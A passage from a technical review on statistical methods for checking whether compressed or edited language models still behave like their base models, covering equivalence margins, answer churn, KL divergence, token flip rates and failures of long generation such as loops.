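Passing TOST on accuracy certifies only that the net change in accuracy is within the margin. Two models whose answers flip on a third of the questions can pass with a 2-point margin if the test has enough questions and the gains and losses balance. If individual answers matter, an evaluator can set a separate limit on churn, the share of answers that flip. In the GPTQ and AWQ case, 1,000 problems are enough to show that churn is below 20 percent, but not that it is below 15 percent.

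### What published claims declare

Singh also audited method papers, model cards and vendors' documentation for claims that compressed models are equivalent to their originals, and found 16 eligible claims. None stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a number taken from the results, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model retained. The document that came closest to setting a tolerance said that "users might have different tolerances on accuracy impact".

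None of the 16 sources released question-by-question results for the tasks its claim was about, although three did so for other tasks. Without these results, readers can't compute churn or run either test. A file containing them is usually only a few megabytes.

Many of the evaluations were nevertheless large. Singh could assess 11 of them and applied a margin of 2 points to all, since no source had set one. Ten had enough questions, even under pessimistic assumptions about churn. The eleventh, from the paper that introduced GPTQ, used 1,838 questions, and whether that was enough depended on the churn Singh assumed. With the corrected formula, the other ten still have enough questions, but the GPTQ evaluation does not. It would need about 1,890 even at the lower quartile of churn in comparable records.

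Singh's audit checks only whether an evaluation was large enough to support its claim. The GPTQ paper's claim may still be true, and Singh doesn't accuse any source of making a false one. The audit is lenient because it adds up the questions from all the benchmarks behind a claim. A total of 42,701 questions can support a claim about the combined score while leaving the result on one short benchmark uncertain.

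### Who should set the margin

The result of an equivalence test can depend on the choice of margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares pairs of language models that differ in how they route text to their components. With a margin of 0.02 in prediction loss, 5 of the 10 pairs passed, and with a margin of 0.03 all 10 did, so anyone who chooses between those margins after seeing the results is in effect choosing the conclusion.

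Researchers justify their margins in various ways. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation, and also reports results for 5 and 7 points. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) sets a margin of 5 points because the gap between its two groups of models is 30 to 48 points. In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) set a margin of 10 points before comparing models' accuracy on the same kinds of puzzles in English and Korean. Under that margin, a model that scored 49.5 percent in English and 44.5 percent in Korean counted as equivalent.

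A margin of ten points may be reasonable for comparing languages, but it would be far too generous for a compressed model that is supposed to behave like the original. The spread of the scores is also a poor guide, because it has no direct connection to the harm a change would do. Translating the margin into consequences is more informative. For the assistant that declines to give medication doses, a 2-point margin on correct refusals allows up to 20 more answers that give a dose per 1,000 such requests. A hospital would be unlikely to accept that, though it might accept 20 more clumsy sentences per 1,000 answers.

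The people who bear those consequences, or someone acting for them, are therefore better placed to set the margin than the developer, who benefits from a wide one. For generic drugs, the regulator sets the margin. The 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two drugs' average absorption usually has to lie between 80 and 125 percent, and the manufacturer can't widen that range after a disappointing trial. There is no such convention for language models, but a developer can at least agree on a margin with the model's users and publish it before testing.

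Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, give an example of a margin chosen after the results were in. They used steering vectors to change how often models proposed harmful actions with software tools, and compared vectors built with labels from the model's own answers to vectors built with labels from a 4-bit copy's answers. A reviewer suggested a margin of 7 points for judging whether the two versions had the same effect, and all five comparisons passed. The researchers acknowledge that they had not set the margin beforehand and that no independent evidence shows a 7-point difference to be negligible.

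The margin was too wide for at least one model. In Ministral-3-8B, the vectors changed the rate of harmful actions by only about 6 or 7 points, so a vector with no effect could differ from a working one by less than 7 points.

The confidence intervals are more informative than the verdict. The bound furthest from zero was −5.47 points, so the data support a margin of about 5.5 points for all five comparisons. For the two comparisons in Ministral-3-8B, the data support margins of about 3.4 and 1.1 points.

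Researchers without an agreed margin can report the tightest margin that the data support, which is the end of the 90 percent interval further from zero. In the GPTQ and AWQ case, this is about 2.8 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports such figures for its null results and calls them exclusion bounds, meaning that they rule out larger effects without declaring the remaining ones immaterial. The paper considers one of its bounds, 0.427 standard deviations, so wide that the result is inconclusive. By contrast, Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested whether models can tell that someone has altered their internal activations. Over 11,216 paired trials, the models' reports were better than guessing by less than 0.15 percentage points on a standard measure of discrimination, a difference so small that few readers would need an agreed margin to interpret it.

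### Testing many behaviors at once

A developer who wants to show that nothing changed except what was intended has to test many behaviors, not just accuracy on one benchmark. Suppose the developer runs 67 independent equivalence tests, each with enough questions that an unchanged model passes it 95 percent of the time. The probability that an unchanged model passes all of them is 0.95^67, or about 3 percent. Tests for a difference have the same problem. If the developer runs 67 of those at the 5 percent threshold, an unchanged model sets off at least one false alarm 97 percent of the time, and between three and four false alarms on average.

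The remedy depends on what the developer wants to claim. To claim that all 67 behaviors are within their margins, the developer can keep the threshold for each test at 5 percent. A behavior outside its margin has at most a 5 percent chance of passing its test, so a model with such a behavior has at most a 5 percent chance of passing all 67. But each test needs more power, because an unchanged model must pass each one about 99.7 percent of the time to have an 80 percent chance of passing them all. With a margin of 2 points and churn of 17.66 percent, that takes about 9,300 questions per behavior, compared with 3,781 for a single test.

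If the developer instead publishes a list of the behaviors that passed, each entry is a separate claim, and false claims can accumulate. The simplest correction is to divide the 5 percent by the number of claims. Bonás and colleagues did this for their five comparisons, so each one-sided test used 1 percent and the confidence level of the intervals rose to 98 percent. With 67 behaviors, it would be 99.85 percent.

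Tests that share prompts, or that measure behaviors that tend to change together, are not independent. An unchanged model's chance of passing all of them is then usually higher than 3 percent, but the exact chance is hard to calculate. One can estimate it by running the whole set of tests on the base model against itself many times and counting how often every test passes.

Averaging the 67 behaviors into one score would avoid the problem, but a gain in one behavior could then cancel out a loss in another, as gains and losses on individual questions do in a net delta. It is usually better to choose a few behaviors whose failure would do real harm, set a margin for each in advance and give them most of the questions. For each of the others, the developer can report the tightest margin the data support, even if it is wide.

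## Comparing next-token probabilities

A developer who can run both models can compare the probabilities they give to the next token. The developer feeds both models the same fixed text, so that at every position they predict from the same preceding tokens, a method called teacher forcing. A text of 500 tokens gives about 500 comparisons. This works on any text, whereas benchmarks need questions with known answers. The result also reflects changes too small to alter an answer, which don't affect a benchmark score.

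### Three measures of difference

Suppose that only three tokens, A, B and C, are possible at some position, and that the models give them these probabilities:

| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Modified model | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Half the absolute difference | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | **0.1** (total variation) |
| Smaller of the two | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | **0.9** (expected acceptance rate) |
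| Base × ln(base / modified) | 0.109 | −0.086 | 0 | **0.023** (KL divergence) |

Total variation is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Here a tenth moves from A to B. The formula halves the sum of the absolute differences because that sum counts the tenth twice, as a loss for A and as a gain for B.

The expected acceptance rate is one minus the total variation between the two models' next-token distributions. The name comes from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and a large model accepts or rejects them. If the total variation is 0.1, the two models pick the same token 90 percent of the time when their random draws are linked to agree as often as possible.

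KL divergence is the average log ratio of the base model's probabilities to the modified model's, over tokens sampled from the base model. It is zero only if the distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. It also measures how much evidence each token of the base model's text provides, on average, that the base model wrote it. At 0.023 nats per token, it would take about 130 tokens on average for that evidence to favor the base model by 20 to 1.

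In this example A remains the most likely token, so the position doesn't count toward the token flip rate, which is the share of positions at which the two models' most likely tokens differ. Like any comparison at temperature zero, this rate misses changes that leave the most likely token the same, even if the probability of the second most likely token rises from 0.05 to 0.35.

All these measures treat tokens as unrelated symbols. Moving a tenth of the probability from "safe" to "unsafe" gives the same total variation as moving it from "Yes" to "yes". Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) proved in *Accuracy is Not Enough* that grouping tokens, such as all the ways to say yes, can never increase total variation. The single-token figure is therefore an upper limit on the difference in meaning at that position, and can be far higher than the actual difference. When they compressed Teuken-7B,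 an open language model, to 4 bits and tested it on questions about everyday physics, total variation at the start of the answer was 0.56, but only 4.84 percent of the answers flipped and accuracy fell from 68.9 to 68.7 percent. Part of this gap is probably because the benchmark scores whole answers rather than their first tokens.

### The direction of KL

KL divergence depends on which model's probabilities are used to weight the average. In the example the choice barely matters, since KL is 0.023 under the base model and 0.024 under the modified one. The difference is large when one model gives almost no probability to a token that the other sometimes produces. Suppose the base model gives a token a probability of 1 percent, the modified model gives it one in a million, and a single other token takes up the rest. KL is then 0.082 nats under the base model and 0.010 under the modified model.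 If the modified model instead gives the token 1 percent and the base model gives it one in a million, the two figures swap. Total variation is 0.01 either way.

The usual direction, which takes the average under the base model, is therefore more sensitive to behaviors the modified model has lost than to those it has gained. New behaviors may matter more after a safety patch, so it makes sense to compute both directions.

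KL can become infinite when a probability is exactly zero, which happens in practice because many sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens. *TempQuant* (2026) avoids infinite values by mixing a small amount of a uniform distribution into both models' probabilities, but the penalty for a missing token then depends on that amount. Jensen–Shannon divergence also avoids them by comparing each model with the average of the two. It is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69.

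Small KL values are also easy to miscalculate. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026), converting the logits of 8-bit models to a coarser number format before calculating KL changed the result by 31 to 124 percent. In a separate comparison of individual layers, a built-in function in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, returned negative averages for 24 layers, although KL cannot be negative. For 3-bit and 4-bit models, whose KL was between 0.1 and 1 nat, the methods that gave finite results agreed to within 0.1 percent. The errors are therefore worst when the two models are almost identical, so they most affect developers who want to claim that nothing has changed.

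The noise floor needs care because KL and total variation can't be negative, so even tiny rounding differences produce a positive average. Rounding can raise or lower a benchmark score, so its effects there partly cancel.

### How divergence turns into changed tokens

Most people understand "2 percent of tokens changed" more easily than a KL of 0.02. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how KL converts into the percentage of tokens changed, using 802 altered copies of 19 open models on five collections of text. The nine kinds of alteration included several quantization methods, deleted weights, removed layers and random noise.

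The token flip rate was close to total variation. The median ratio between the two was 1.05, and 95 percent of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. If total variation averages 0.02 over a text, the most likely token has probably changed at about 2 percent of the positions in that text.

Flips tracked the square root of KL rather than KL itself. KL grows with the square of a small change, because it is at its minimum when the models are identical and a smooth curve is flat near its minimum. Halving the change in the example gives the modified model probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.1. Total variation then halves, from 0.1 to 0.05, but KL falls to about a quarter of its value, from 0.023 to 0.006.

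The most likely next token flips when a modification closes the gap between the logits of the top two tokens. A small shift in that gap can flip the token only at positions where the gap was already smaller than the shift, and only if the shift narrows the gap. Doubling the shift roughly doubles the number of such positions, and therefore the number of flips. Because KL grows with the square of the shift, the number of flips is roughly proportional to the square root of KL.

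When developers advertise an improvement in KL, token flips may have fallen proportionally less. Google trained some versions of its Gemma 3 models to withstand 4-bit rounding. Felicio found that this training cut KL to 29–57 percent of its value under ordinary 4-bit rounding, but cut token flips only to 55–77 percent.

The square-root rule held well for KL between 0.001 and 0.25 nats, which covers most quantization to 4 bits or more. Above 0.25 nats, it predicts too few flips. The rule fails at 2 bits, where 94 to 100 percent of the tokens flipped in the copies tested.

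### Why the text matters

The rule also needs a conversion factor that, multiplied by the square root of KL, gives the token flip rate. Across 54 combinations of model and text, Felicio found factors from 0.13 to 0.57. For a single model, changing the text collection changed the factor by 1.6 to 2.6 times.

Most of this variation comes from averaging KL over tokens before taking the root. Suppose every position in one text has a KL of 0.001, while in another text one position in a hundred has a KL of 0.1 and the rest have none. Both texts have an average KL of 0.001, but the number of flips scales with the average of the square roots, which is 0.032 for the first text and 0.003 for the second. The first text therefore has about ten times as many flips. Ordinary prose resembles the first text, while solutions to school mathematics problems resemble the second, because most of their tokens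 are nearly certain and the divergence is concentrated in a few.

Comparing KL figures from different reports is therefore risky. Felicio examined all pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10 percent. The copy with more flips had the lower KL in 0.2 percent of pairs that shared a base model and a text, but in 10.8 percent of pairs that differed in both. It had the lower total variation in 1.3 percent of the pairs that differed in both.

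Repetitive generated text can also distort the measurement. When Felicio had chat models continue raw encyclopedia text at temperature zero, nearly all the Gemma outputs fell into loops, with most of their four-token phrases repeated. The conversion factor dropped about tenfold, and Felicio discarded those texts. A model in a loop is almost certain of the next token, so few predictions flip, and a developer who didn't read the text might mistake the low flip rate for fidelity to the base model.

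The comparison also depends on which model wrote the text. Text from the base model tests both models only in contexts that the base model produces. If the modified model has a new tendency to drift into legal disclaimers, text without disclaimers will show at most the first step of that drift. Scoring both models on text from the modified model as well would show the later steps.

### Where the predictions failed

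Felicio twice wrote down predictions before generating the data to test them. The first test used eight of the 19 models on a new kind of text, short Python programs. Two predictions held for all eight models. Flips were roughly proportional to the square root of KL, and the ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05, within the wide predicted range of 0.76 to 1.29.

The three other predictions, all about KL, did badly. One was that every kind of compression would stay within 5.5 percent of a shared curve relating KL to flips. It failed for all eight models, with deviations of up to 43 percent. The test was unreasonably strict, since only 38 percent of the original data would have passed it, but the deviations were also about three times as large on code as on the earlier texts. The predicted conversion factor was off by more than the allowed 15 percent for five of the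 eight models.

The second test used three new models and, for some copies, the compression software that people deploy. Among those copies, 37 of 38 had a ratio of flips to total variation between 0.89 and 1.29. However, the median ratio on code fell below the predicted minimum of 0.99 for two models, trivially for Granite (0.987) and by more for Mistral-Nemo (0.91). Total variation on one text was also predicted to forecast flips on another to within 10 percent, but the median error for Mistral-Nemo was 15.6 percent, though the error with KL was 51.8 percent.

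The ratio is near one because compression changes logits in much the same way as random noise would. No theorem guarantees this. Felicio proved only that a token can't flip unless total variation at that position is at least half the gap between the base model's top two probabilities. In the example with A, B and C, the gap is 0.3, so total variation has to be at least 0.15 for the token to flip. This limit would allow several times more flips than compression produces.

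A fact edit or a steering vector pushes next-token probabilities in a chosen direction, so the ratio of flips to divergence may be quite different. The study did not test fine-tuning, and Felicio warns against assuming the result holds there without checking. A developer who can run both models doesn't need the ratio, because counting flips directly takes no more compute than calculating a divergence.

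### Two standards for lossless compression

*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) distinguishes two standards for treating a compressed model as the same as its base model. The compressed model is task-lossless if its benchmark accuracy matches the base model's to within the variation caused by random sampling. In practice, the paper requires at least 99 percent of the base model's average score. The compressed model is distribution-lossless if its next-token probabilities are practically indistinguishable from the base model's, for which the paper requires an expected acceptance rate of at least 0.99.

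Their method gives each layer its own precision, from 2 to 8 bits, and searches for the smallest average that meets the chosen standard. The second standard took between 1 and 3 more bits per weight:

| Model | Bits for task-lossless | Bits for distribution-lossless |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.72 | 5.70 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.59 | 4.98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.30 | 5.19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.59 | 6.55 |

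For some models the researchers relaxed the acceptance target to 0.985, so not every figure in the last column necessarily meets the 0.99 standard.

A model can meet the first standard and still miss the second by a wide margin. Two other 4-bit methods kept 99.5 and 99.9 percent of Llama-3.3-70B's average score, but their acceptance rates were only 0.962 and 0.954. Even if the random draws were linked to make the models agree as often as possible, these copies would choose a different token from the base model about four times in a hundred.

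The difference between the standards can matter in practice. On school mathematics problems, the task-lossless copy of Qwen3-8B generated 2.2 percent more reasoning tokens than the base model, which makes it slightly more expensive to run. Its accuracy was, if anything, a little higher. The distribution-lossless copy generated no more reasoning tokens than the base model.

Helcig and colleagues chose the 0.99 threshold without deriving it from any harm that a larger difference would do. The threshold applies to each token, so differences compound over a long answer. It covers only the text on which they measured it, and only the base model's ten most likely tokens at each position. When they ran the distribution-lossless Qwen3-8B on 15 other prompts, its most likely token differed from the base model's at 124 of 6,531 positions, or 1.9 percent. An acceptance rate of 0.99 corresponds to a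 total variation of 0.01, which by Felicio's ratio would imply a difference at about 1 percent of positions. Agreement varied by prompt, from 99.6 percent for a cookie recipe to 96.1 percent for an explanation of mRNA vaccines.

The researchers describe all 124 changes as minor variations in style, with no factual errors. That is reassuring for ordinary requests, but 15 prompts can't rule out rare failures. "Practically indistinguishable" is slightly overstated. This copy had a KL of 0.0023 nats, so after roughly 1,300 tokens, someone with access to both models' probabilities could expect to tell the base model's text from the copy's at odds of 20 to 1.

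### Closer is not always better

The distribution-lossless copy of Qwen3-8B kept 99.3 percent of the base model's average benchmark score, while the smaller, less faithful copy kept 100.3 percent. This difference is probably due to chance, but people who choose among quantized models often use KL divergence as a substitute for benchmarks that takes less compute, and assume that the copy with the lowest KL divergence is the best.

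Nikolić and colleagues compared KL divergence from the base model with average benchmark scores for 28 quantized copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model. The rank correlation was −0.72, so copies further from the base model tended to score lower. Among the 17 copies closest to the base, the correlation was 0.00. For 41 copies of Devstral-Small-2, a coding model, it was −0.86 overall and −0.24 among the closest 16. KL therefore helps identify badly damaged copies but is little help in choosing among the good ones.

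They explain this with the formula for the net delta given earlier, churn × (2f − 1), where churn is the share of answers that flip and f is the share of flips that are gains. If 100 of 1,000 answers flip, the score rises by 2 points when 60 of the flips are gains and falls by 2 points when only 40 are. Among the Qwen copies near the base, KL had a correlation of 0.94 with churn but only −0.14 with f. Across all 28 copies, its correlation with f was −0.70. The overall link between KL and quality is strong because badly damaged copies change more answers, mostly for the worse.

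Two modified models can be equally far from their base model in next-token probabilities but differ widely in accuracy. In an example from Felicio, two methods for deleting weights each moved Gemma-3-4B a KL of 0.10 nats from its base model on school mathematics problems, with nearly the same token flip rate. One method lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while the other raised it by 4.8.

The correlation of 0.00 is imprecise because it comes from only 17 models, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.53 to +0.54. Nikolić and colleagues also chose the cutoff for close copies so that the correlation among them would not be significant. As a check, they instead included every copy that kept at least 99 percent of the base model's score, and found a correlation of −0.07. But selecting copies by score removes most of the variation in scores, which weakens any correlation. The 17 copies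 all scored between 0.707 and 0.731, and part of that spread is presumably noise, which no measure could predict.

The authors also have a commercial interest, since all four list an affiliation with ByteShape, which publishes quantized models. The company made 10 of the 28 Qwen copies, including the one with the highest score, which had the second-highest KL of the 17 near the base. A finding that KL doesn't matter much in this range therefore favors its products. The paper lists every model's KL and score, so readers can check the result. Without ByteShape's two copies among the 17, the correlation changes from 0.00 to about −0.28, which is still compatible with zero for 15 models but makes the finding less striking.

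Their most direct test doesn't require a cutoff. For each coding problem that exactly one of two copies had solved, they picked the copy with the lower KL on that problem. Across five pairs of copies, this chose the successful one 42 to 49 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. All five pairs included the same ByteShape copy, so the five results are far from independent.

KL can still measure whether a model has changed, but a developer who promises that the modified model is no worse than its base has to run the benchmarks.

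### What an average hides

The average difference between two models' next-token probabilities can be small even when the models behave very differently. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The base model solved about 8 percent of problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and the trained versions solved about 25 and 45 percent. Yet the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the base model's next-token probabilities was close to zero at more than 98 percent of positions for the first version and more than 83 percent for the second.

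The team then tested whether the few remaining positions accounted for the improvement. They let the base model write the solutions, but wherever the two models' probabilities differed by more than a threshold, they drew the token from the trained model. For the first version, replacing 38 tokens per solution, or 3.9 percent, was enough to reach the trained model's accuracy. In the reverse experiment, giving the trained model 29 of the base model's tokens per solution brought its accuracy back down to about 8 percent. The second version needed more replacements, about 8 percent of tokens in one direction and 10 percent in the other. Most of the replaced tokens looked reasonable, so reading the differences one by one would probably not have revealed how much they mattered.

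A side effect can be concentrated in as few tokens as the changes that reinforcement learning is meant to make. Suppose, as before, that compression makes the assistant give medication doses again. One prompt in 1,000 asks for a dose, and the base model's answers are 200 tokens long. The choice between declining and answering may depend entirely on the first token. Teacher forcing then gives both models the start of the base model's refusal as context, so the compressed model predicts the rest almost as well as the base model does. Even if total variation at the first token is 1, the maximum, it adds only 0.000005 to the average over all tokens. An acceptance threshold of 0.99 allows an average of 0.01, which is 2,000 times as much.

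The developer can improve the comparison by averaging the divergence separately for each kind of prompt, reporting it separately for the first few tokens of each answer, and reading the text at the positions where it is largest. This works only if the prompt bank contains requests for doses.

### Inside and outside the target region

When a modification is meant to change a model's outputs, some divergence is a sign that it worked. Suppose editing a fact raises the probability of the new answer from 1 percent to 85 percent, while all other tokens keep their probabilities relative to one another. KL at that position is 1.8 nats and total variation is 0.84. If such positions make up 1 percent of the test, they add 0.018 nats to the average, about eight times the overall KL of the distribution-lossless Qwen3-8B. An average that includes these positions would make a failed edit look better than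 a successful one, since an edit that changed nothing would produce no divergence.

Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, therefore measured KL separately on three kinds of prompts after making 3,000 edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct. On the edited and rephrased prompts, they also computed it with the new answer left out and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. In the example above, that figure would be zero. They compared a standard fine-tuning method with their own, which penalizes changes to the other tokens:

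| KL where the model gives its answer, in nats | Standard fine-tuning | KLOD |
|---|---|---|
| Edited prompts, all tokens | 15.9 | 4.9 |
| Edited prompts, new answer left out | 9.0 | 0.15 |
| Rephrased prompts, all tokens | 10.1 | 1.8 |
| Rephrased prompts, new answer left out | 8.1 | 0.58 |
| Unrelated prompts, all tokens | 10.1 | 1.1 |

Both methods got the model to give more than 99 percent of the new answers. With KLOD, almost all the divergence on the edited prompts came from the new answer, while standard fine-tuning also disrupted the probabilities of the alternatives. KLOD's low KL on the edited prompts is unsurprising because the method trains the model to keep it low there. The unrelated prompts are a fairer test, and KLOD's divergence of 1.1 nats on them is still large. The model kept only 45 percent of its old predictions on those prompts after KLOD, compared with less than 2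 percent after standard fine-tuning.

Measuring intended effects and side effects separately also allows a fair comparison of modifications. A strong steering vector usually has larger effects of both kinds than a weak one. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) therefore sets a limit on KL divergence on neutral sentences and compares how large an intended effect each vector achieves within it. The limit covers only the next token after each sentence, so it can't rule out side effects that appear later in an answer.

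Leaving out one token works for a fact with a short answer, but not for the patch that makes an assistant decline requests for doses, because that patch is supposed to change the whole answer. On those requests, divergence can show that something changed, but someone has to read the refusals to judge whether they are sensible. On other prompts, the developer should compute divergence separately for those that resemble the target, such as "How does a pharmacist check a dose?", and for unrelated ones. With 50 similar prompts and 5,000 unrelated ones, an average total variation of 0.5 on the similar prompts raises the pooled average by only about 0.005.

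## Long answers and long conversations

Comparisons of next-token probabilities use teacher forcing, which gives both models the same text as input. In normal use, however, each token a model generates becomes part of its input for the next token, and each reply in a chat becomes part of its input for the next reply. Free-running generation reproduces this by having each model continue from its own earlier output. It can reveal faults that teacher forcing misses, since one changed token can lead the modified model into text that the base model would never write. The outputs are also harder to compare, because the two models have different inputs after the first changed token.

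### How small differences add up

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the log ratio between two models for a whole answer is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. Averaging over the answers that the base model writes gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_t E[ KL( P(· | y_<t) ‖ Q(· | y_<t) ) ]

Here P is the base model's distribution over whole answers, Q is the modified model's, y_<t is the text before position t, and E is the average over texts the base model writes. For example, the distribution-lossless copy of Qwen3-8B had a KL of 0.0023 nats per token. If that figure held throughout a 500-token answer, the total KL would be about 1.15 nats.

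Teacher forcing estimates the KL for whole answers only if the fixed text was sampled from the base model. On an encyclopedia article, it measures something else, because the base model would have written different text.

Longer answers are also less likely to be identical. If the two models choose the same token 99 percent of the time, and agreement at each position is independent of the others, they produce the same 500-token answer about 0.7 percent of the time (0.99^500), and half of their answers differ by token 69. With 99.9 percent agreement per token, about 61 percent of 500-token answers are identical.

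In practice, disagreements are not independent across positions. They tend to occur where the top tokens are almost equally likely, and some prompts have more of these positions than others. If the models agree everywhere on half of the prompts and at 98 percent of positions on the other half, average agreement is 99 percent, but only about half of the answers are identical. A developer who needs to know how many answers change has to generate them and count the ones that differ.

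A modified model can also have a serious fault even when KL on the base model's text is low. Suppose that at every position the modified model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting to repeat itself and then never stops, while the base model practically never does this. On the base model's text, KL is only 0.001 nats per token, less than half the figure for the distribution-lossless copy. Total variation is 0.001, a tenth of what an acceptance rate of 0.99 allows. But 39 percent of the modified model's answers would be stuck in a loop by token 500, and 95 percent by token 3,000. The base model's text contains no loops, so KL on that text reflects only the small chance of entering one. Scoring both models on the modified model's text helps, but both can predict the next token with near certainty inside a loop and so look alike, as with Felicio's looping texts.

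### When different text means different behavior

Two models can write different text without behaving differently in any way that matters. Even the base model gives different answers to most open-ended requests when sampled twice.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared the text and outcomes that the same models produced in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16. FP16 stores numbers more precisely, while BF16 covers a wider range. At temperature zero, between 49 and 100 percent of prompts produced different text in the two formats, depending on the model and benchmark. Repeated runs within one format produced identical text, so the format caused the differences.

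The answers diverged at tokens where the top two logits were close. For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, 59 of 100 answers to GSM8K mathematics problems differed. In 30 of those 59, the top two logits were exactly tied at the first changed token. In the answers that stayed the same, the median gap between the top two logits at the positions checked was 5.9.

The effect of switching between BF16 and FP16 depended on the task. Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical code in both formats for only 26.2 percent of the 164 HumanEval programming problems, but the pass or fail result was the same for 97.6 percent. On 100 GSM8K problems, 19 of the same model's answers switched between right and wrong. Nine were right only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so accuracy was 27 percent in BF16 and 28 percent in FP16. Llama-3.2-3B solved 66 percent of the GSM8K problems when prompted in its usual chat format,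 and only 2 percent of its answers switched between right and wrong.

These results complicate studies of compression. Switching between two 16-bit formats caused 19 percent churn in one case, though few developers would regard that as modifying a model. If a developer runs the base model in one format and the modified model in another, some of the measured churn may come from the difference in format.

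Developers should therefore compare the properties that matter to users. For a mathematics problem or a program, the final answer matters most. Length also matters because longer answers cost more and take longer. Developers should also report the share of answers that reach the token limit, since the limit caps the average length and can hide how often a model fails to stop. Counting repeated phrases can detect loops. People or a judge model can rate tone without knowing which model wrote each reply. All these comparisons need the same control as before, a comparison of the base model with itself.

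Such properties can change independently of accuracy. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) examined whether quantized models keep reasoning in the expected language. On a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, average accuracy fell by 3.39 points with GPTQ, 2.53 with AWQ and 0.80 with another 4-bit method, AutoRound. But across the study, AWQ and GPTQ preserved or improved language consistency more often than AutoRound did. A developer who chose by accuracy alone could therefore pick a model that reasons in the wrong language more often.

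### Compressed models that do not finish

In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example of a fault that short tests miss. They compressed Qwen3 models to fewer than 3 bits per weight, which left them unable to solve any of the mathematics or coding test problems. They then retrained the compressed models to match the base models' next-token probabilities on fixed text. This restored much of the performance on short questions, but far less on problems that require long solutions.

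For Qwen3-0.6B at 2.79 bits per weight, the average score on nine short question-answering benchmarks fell only from 46.1 to 43.4 percent. These benchmarks compare the probabilities of listed options, so the model writes nothing. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems that need written solutions, accuracy fell from 27.2 to 10.4 percent. The researchers examined 200 answers from each of two benchmarks at temperature zero. The last column of the table shows the same compressed model after further training on text that it wrote itself:

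| | Base model | Compressed model | After training on its own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: reached the token limit | 27% | 95% | 53% |
| MATH-500: ended in repetition | 12% | 70% | 17% |
| GSM8K: reached the token limit | 5% | 32% | 5% |
| GSM8K: ended in repetition | 2% | 30% | 2% |

The base and compressed models finished their answers at similar rates for the first few dozen tokens. The rates diverged later, so a test limited to short outputs would have missed most of the difference.

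Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to compounding errors. The compressed model learned to continue text written by others, but in use it has to continue its own slightly altered text. The further training, which used the model's own text, supports this explanation. It raised MATH-500 accuracy to 24.2 percent, while in a separate comparison the same number of additional steps on fixed text raised it only to 15.6 percent. However, the training on the model's own text also rewarded correct answers, which may explain part of the gain.

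Six compressed copies of three Qwen3 models lost more performance on tasks with longer answers. The copies kept 86 percent of the base models' performance on short questions, 56 to 59 percent on tasks where the base models wrote about 130 tokens, 27 percent where they wrote about 410, and 16 percent where they wrote about 3,200. The tasks with longer answers are probably also harder, which could explain part of this pattern.

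Quantization can also make reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, less accurate and more verbose. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, quantized five of these models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest model stayed close to its base model in accuracy and answer length under milder settings such as 4-bit weights. With 3-bit AWQ, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 85.6 to 47.0 percent, and its average chain of thought grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens.

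Lotfi and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the errors by cause, after adjusting its instructions until it agreed with human labels more than 95 percent of the time. They call an error "overthinking" if the model reaches the correct solution but doesn't give it as the final answer. Overthinking accounted for 19 of the base model's 72 errors and 139 of the quantized model's 265, so it made up 120 of the 193 additional errors. Other errors, such as mistakes in logic or arithmetic, also more than doubled, from 53 to 126.

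Teacher forcing, in which both models read the same text, helped find the cause. The models' next-token probabilities differed most at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which often start a new line of reasoning, and least at mathematical and formatting symbols. The researchers then lowered the logits of 50 such words while the quantized model wrote. Overthinking errors fell from 139 to 58 and accuracy rose to 61.2 percent, whereas lowering the logits of 50 random tokens had almost no effect. The improvement may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers report the best of several penalty strengths. The penalty also shortened the base models' answers by 6 to 10 percent, so it reduces a tendency that exists before quantization.

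Answer length alone is not a reliable warning sign, though. Quantizing a 14-billion-parameter model to 3 bits with GPTQ lowered its average accuracy by 5.2 points, while its answers shortened from 8,500 to 8,300 tokens.

### Does divergence keep growing with length?

Du and colleagues expected longer answers to diverge more often, because they contain more close calls. To test this, they raised the token limit from 256 to 1,024 and ran two models on 50 MATH-500 problems in both number formats. The answers were about three times as long as on GSM8K, but the share of identical answers hardly changed:

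| | GSM8K, about 170 tokens | MATH-500 | Average length on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 41% identical | 44% identical | 606 tokens |
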